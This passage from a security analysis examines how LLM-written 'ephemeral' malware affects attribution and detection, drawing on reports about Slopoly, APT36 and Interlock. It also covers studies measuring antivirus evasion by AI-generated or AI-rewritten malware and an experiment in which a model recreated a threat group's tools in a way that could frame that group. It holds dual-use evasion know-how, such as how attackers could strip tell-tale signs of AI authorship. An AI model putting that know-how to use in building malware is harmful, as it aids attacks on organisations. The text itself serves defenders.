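Mühr also forecasts what AI will do to the people who investigate attacks. If an LLM can write a backdoor in minutes, a gang can use it on one victim, throw it away and generate another for the next. IBM X-Force calls this "ephemeral malware". The argument runs as follows:

1. LLMs have made software much cheaper to write, including malware.
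2. Attackers can therefore afford new tools for each attack instead of reusing old ones.
3. Analysts link attacks by finding the same code in them, and they estimate attackers' skill from the quality of that code.
4. If code stops recurring, both kinds of evidence get weaker. So do signatures, because a pattern taken from one victim's malware won't match the next victim's.

X-Force adds that AI authorship will be harder to spot in compiled programs than in scripts like Slopoly.

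Hive0163 is a poor example of this so far because, as far as anyone knows, it used Slopoly only once, alongside backdoors it has used repeatedly.

### A spy group with new malware every day

APT36, a Pakistan-based espionage group that mainly targets the Indian government, is a better example. *APT36*, a Bitdefender report by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, describes the group producing new AI-assisted malware variants daily, often in unusual programming languages such as Nim, Zig and Crystal. Some didn't work. One password stealer had a placeholder where its server address belonged, so it couldn't send the passwords anywhere.

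Bitdefender still linked the activity to APT36 with medium confidence, partly because of an important clue, a loader called warcode.exe that was known from older campaigns. The group had kept its proven tools in case the new ones failed. Hive0163 likewise had NodeSnake and InterlockRAT in the network with Slopoly. While disposable malware keeps breaking, attackers have a reason to keep reliable tools that analysts can recognise, but this will help analysts less as models write better code.

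Changing the programming language didn't hide every similarity either. APT36's ZigShell and CrystalShell were written in Zig and Crystal, but they used almost the same commands and message formats.

### Extortionists have to identify themselves

Interlock changes its files for each target, so AWS left most file hashes out of its published indicators. AWS could still identify the group from the ransom note, the negotiation site and the victim labels. A gang can't easily do without these, because it has to tell victims whom to pay. It could use a new name for every attack, but it would then lose any reputation for keeping its promises to victims who pay.

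AWS also recorded a fingerprint of how the attackers' software opened encrypted connections. The same fingerprint appeared in January and March, although the attacks came from different addresses. Unrelated programs can share such a fingerprint, so it is only supporting evidence, but it still matches after changes to the software that would stop a file hash from matching.

X-Force linked Slopoly to Hive0163 from the rest of the intrusion, not from the script's style. If the victim had found Slopoly before the ransomware ran, with no trace of the other backdoors, investigators would have had only an unfamiliar script and server, and probably could not have identified the group. Identifying the group would be most useful at that stage because it would warn the victim to expect data theft and encryption. Ephemeral malware would therefore hinder attribution most in attacks that defenders catch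 early.

Espionage groups don't leave ransom notes, so investigators depend more on code and servers to identify them. Companies still make such attributions. TrendAI (2026), the enterprise business of the security company Trend Micro, attributed AI-assisted malware development to China-aligned attackers in the first half of the year. This doesn't show how often such attributions are correct.

### Who supplies whom

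Recurring code matters more in working out how gangs and their suppliers are connected. IBM's report on Interlock and Rhysida relies heavily on shared code, crypters and the certificates that criminals use to sign their programs. For example, IBM considers the most striking similarity between NodeSnake and the Python backdoor ModeloRAT to be that both check their decrypted messages for the same four bytes.

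IBM acknowledges that many of its conclusions assume the malware isn't widely available. Easily produced backdoors that all look alike would undermine that assumption. Suppose, hypothetically, that a quirk appears in 60% of one developer's backdoors and 1% of everyone else's. Finding the quirk in a new sample makes the odds that this developer wrote it 60 times higher. If a popular LLM starts putting the same quirk into 30% of everyone else's backdoors, finding it only doubles the odds.

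A backdoor is hard to replace completely because the client and the C2 server have to use the same message format. If a gang rewrites only the client, analysts can still match the format. Slopoly, for example, labels its requests for instructions "wait_command". To remove that clue, the attackers would have to change the server as well, and a mistake could cut them off from their own victim. An LLM makes the rewriting easier, but the attackers still have to test the result.

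X-Force is concerned that related attacks will look unrelated, but AI can also create misleading similarities between attacks by different groups. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues used a Claude model to recreate tools of the espionage group Earth Alux from Trend Micro's published analysis. The code resembled the original as far as the analysis had described it, though finishing it still took technical skill. An attacker could do this deliberately to frame someone else. Hackers have long planted false clues; North Korean hackers, for example, have put Russian text in their programs.

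Flores and colleagues argue that copycats complicate attribution but defeat only the cruder methods. They recommend the Diamond Model, in which analysts consider the adversary, infrastructure, victim and capabilities together. One of them, Robert McArdle, told Assured (2025) that less mature companies often base attribution on "what the malware looks like". The advice is sensible, but the experiment tested whether AI could imitate a group, not whether analysts using the Diamond Model would detect the imitation.

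Coding style could still help identify the LLM, as *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* found, but that wouldn't identify the attacker when many people use the same model.

### Skill and hidden AI use

X-Force's point about judging skill has the best support. Check Point Research first thought a team had built the VoidLink malware, and learned otherwise only from leaked development files. It now advises analysts to assume that AI may have been involved even when they see no sign of it.

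Slopoly could also mislead in the opposite direction, because an analyst who saw only the script might underestimate Hive0163, which had much better tools. APT36's broken password stealer could cause the same mistake. Code quality was never a perfect guide to skill, since capable attackers sometimes use crude tools, but until recently a large, polished framework at least suggested a team with time and money.

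VoidLink also supports X-Force's claim that compiled programs hide AI authorship better, though compiling doesn't remove every sign. A compiler discards comments but keeps any text that the program will display or log. Several of APT36's compiled programs had emojis in their status messages, which Schipor and colleagues treat as a mark of AI-assisted code. A careful developer could avoid leaving this sign by telling the model not to use emojis.

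### How well antivirus engines recognise new AI-written malware

Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, tested signature-based detection on new AI-written programs. They gave each of eight small code models 120 attack descriptions to implement on both Windows and Linux. The 1,920 attempts produced 977 executable files, which they submitted to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 75 antivirus engines.

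Depending on the model, 43–48% of the samples had no detections from any engine. The median was 3 to 5 detections. Because nearly half the samples had none, that median may cover only those that at least one engine flagged.

These results don't show how much of the problem comes from AI, because signatures can miss any new malware and Saha and Shukla didn't test new human-written programs with the same functions. Some samples may also have been only mildly suspicious, since collecting system information and listing files were among the most common behaviours, and ordinary software does both. Data theft and C2 traffic were less common, probably because the test network had no outside servers. Saha and Shukla reply that every sample combined at least three attack tactics, so a lack of detections doesn't make a program harmless.

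A file scan also tests only part of endpoint protection, the security software that runs on a company's computers. That software can block the website a file comes from, watch a running program, and stop it. AV-Comparatives' *How does the Real-World Protection Test differ from “traditional” static on-demand detection* says that online scanners don't use all these features, and that a full product could very likely stop malware that an online scanner missed.

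A file that goes undetected on VirusTotal may also get past email and web filters. VirusTotal uses command-line versions of antivirus engines, and according to Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015), those filters typically do too. VirusTotal results can also overstate how well commercial products detect malware. VirusTotal says antivirus companies often adjust their engines for its service, for example by making them more likely to flag files than the products they sell.

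Rewriting known malware seems to help attackers less than writing new malware. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used an LLM to make 618 variants of ten existing Windows malware programs. About 73% of the variants were flagged by fewer antivirus engines than the originals, but detections typically fell by only 10–15% for several of the more complex programs. For the four programs with published averages, an average of 63–72% of VirusTotal's engines still flagged the variants.

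Many of the variants that did better against antivirus engines no longer worked properly. The share that still worked ranged from 20% to 86%, depending on the original program. A person also had to fix errors, which took an average of 1.3 minutes per variant. A gang could do that much work for each victim, but it would also need to check that the malware still worked.

### Does behaviour-based detection hold up?

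X-Force advises defenders to prefer detection based on what a program does, but Saha and Shukla found that this kind of detection can be less accurate on AI-generated malware. They trained seven classifiers on short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The classifiers were 85–94% accurate on ordinary test data and 65–78% accurate on the AI-generated samples. The best one missed 7% of the ordinary malware and 24% of the generated malware.

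These classifiers learned details that can change when someone programs the same action differently. A rule that looks for the action itself should keep working longer. In the experiment by Pianese and colleagues, AI-written PowerShell triggered mostly the same rules as the malware it imitated. But the models that wrote it followed detailed descriptions of existing malware, and a backdoor with a new design might behave less predictably.

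Slopoly shows why the advice is still sound. An LLM could rename every function and rewrite every line, but the backdoor would still have to restart itself, contact a server and run commands. Schipor and colleagues call behaviour malware's "most durable identifier". Defenders could look for a scheduled task that launches PowerShell from an unusual folder, for PowerShell repeatedly opening the command prompt, or for Slopoly's regular traffic. These signs would be the same if a person had written the script.

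Behaviour-based detection works less well when attackers behave like legitimate users. Interlock has used ScreenConnect for remote access, as many IT departments do. APT36 sent commands through Slack, Discord and Google Sheets, which many companies use. A rule that caught all such activity would also interrupt ordinary work, so defenders need to know which programs and accounts normally use each service.

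Unusual programming languages can also help malware get past behaviour-based tools. Schipor and colleagues say many endpoint products lack established behavioural signatures for programs written in Crystal and Zig, but they expect modern products to detect these programs when they tamper with another process or contact a cloud service.

Detection also depends on the security software running. The policy that IBM found on servers probably used by Hive0163 blocked parts of two security products. If the attackers apply such a policy before they install a backdoor, even good detection rules will hardly help. The Cisco attacks began on a system for managing firewalls, where a company may not have the monitoring it uses on employees' computers. AWS recommends several layers of defence, including logs stored separately from the systems they cover, so that an intruder who controls one machine can't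 erase the evidence.

### Blocking the way in

X-Force also recommends disabling the Windows Run box or monitoring the registry key that records the commands people enter there. Both measures target ClickFix before any backdoor arrives, so they apply whether or not an LLM wrote the backdoor.

In the break-in that Sophos investigated, the attackers left the first computer alone for about a day. Monitoring could have given defenders time to respond, but someone would still have had to see the alert and act on it.

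Disabling the Run box blocks only one of the attackers' methods. Arctic Wolf's *Threat Actor Profile Interlock Ransomware* says the group also uses FileFix, a variation in which the victim pastes the command into File Explorer's address bar. Exploiting the Cisco flaw required no action by an employee. Companies also need to limit what a pasted command can do and patch systems that attackers can reach from outside.

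X-Force's remaining advice is to search for the 39 indicators it published, but these could go out of date even if Hive0163 never changed its code. Only one is a file hash, and 33 are Cloudflare tunnel addresses, which the attackers can replace.
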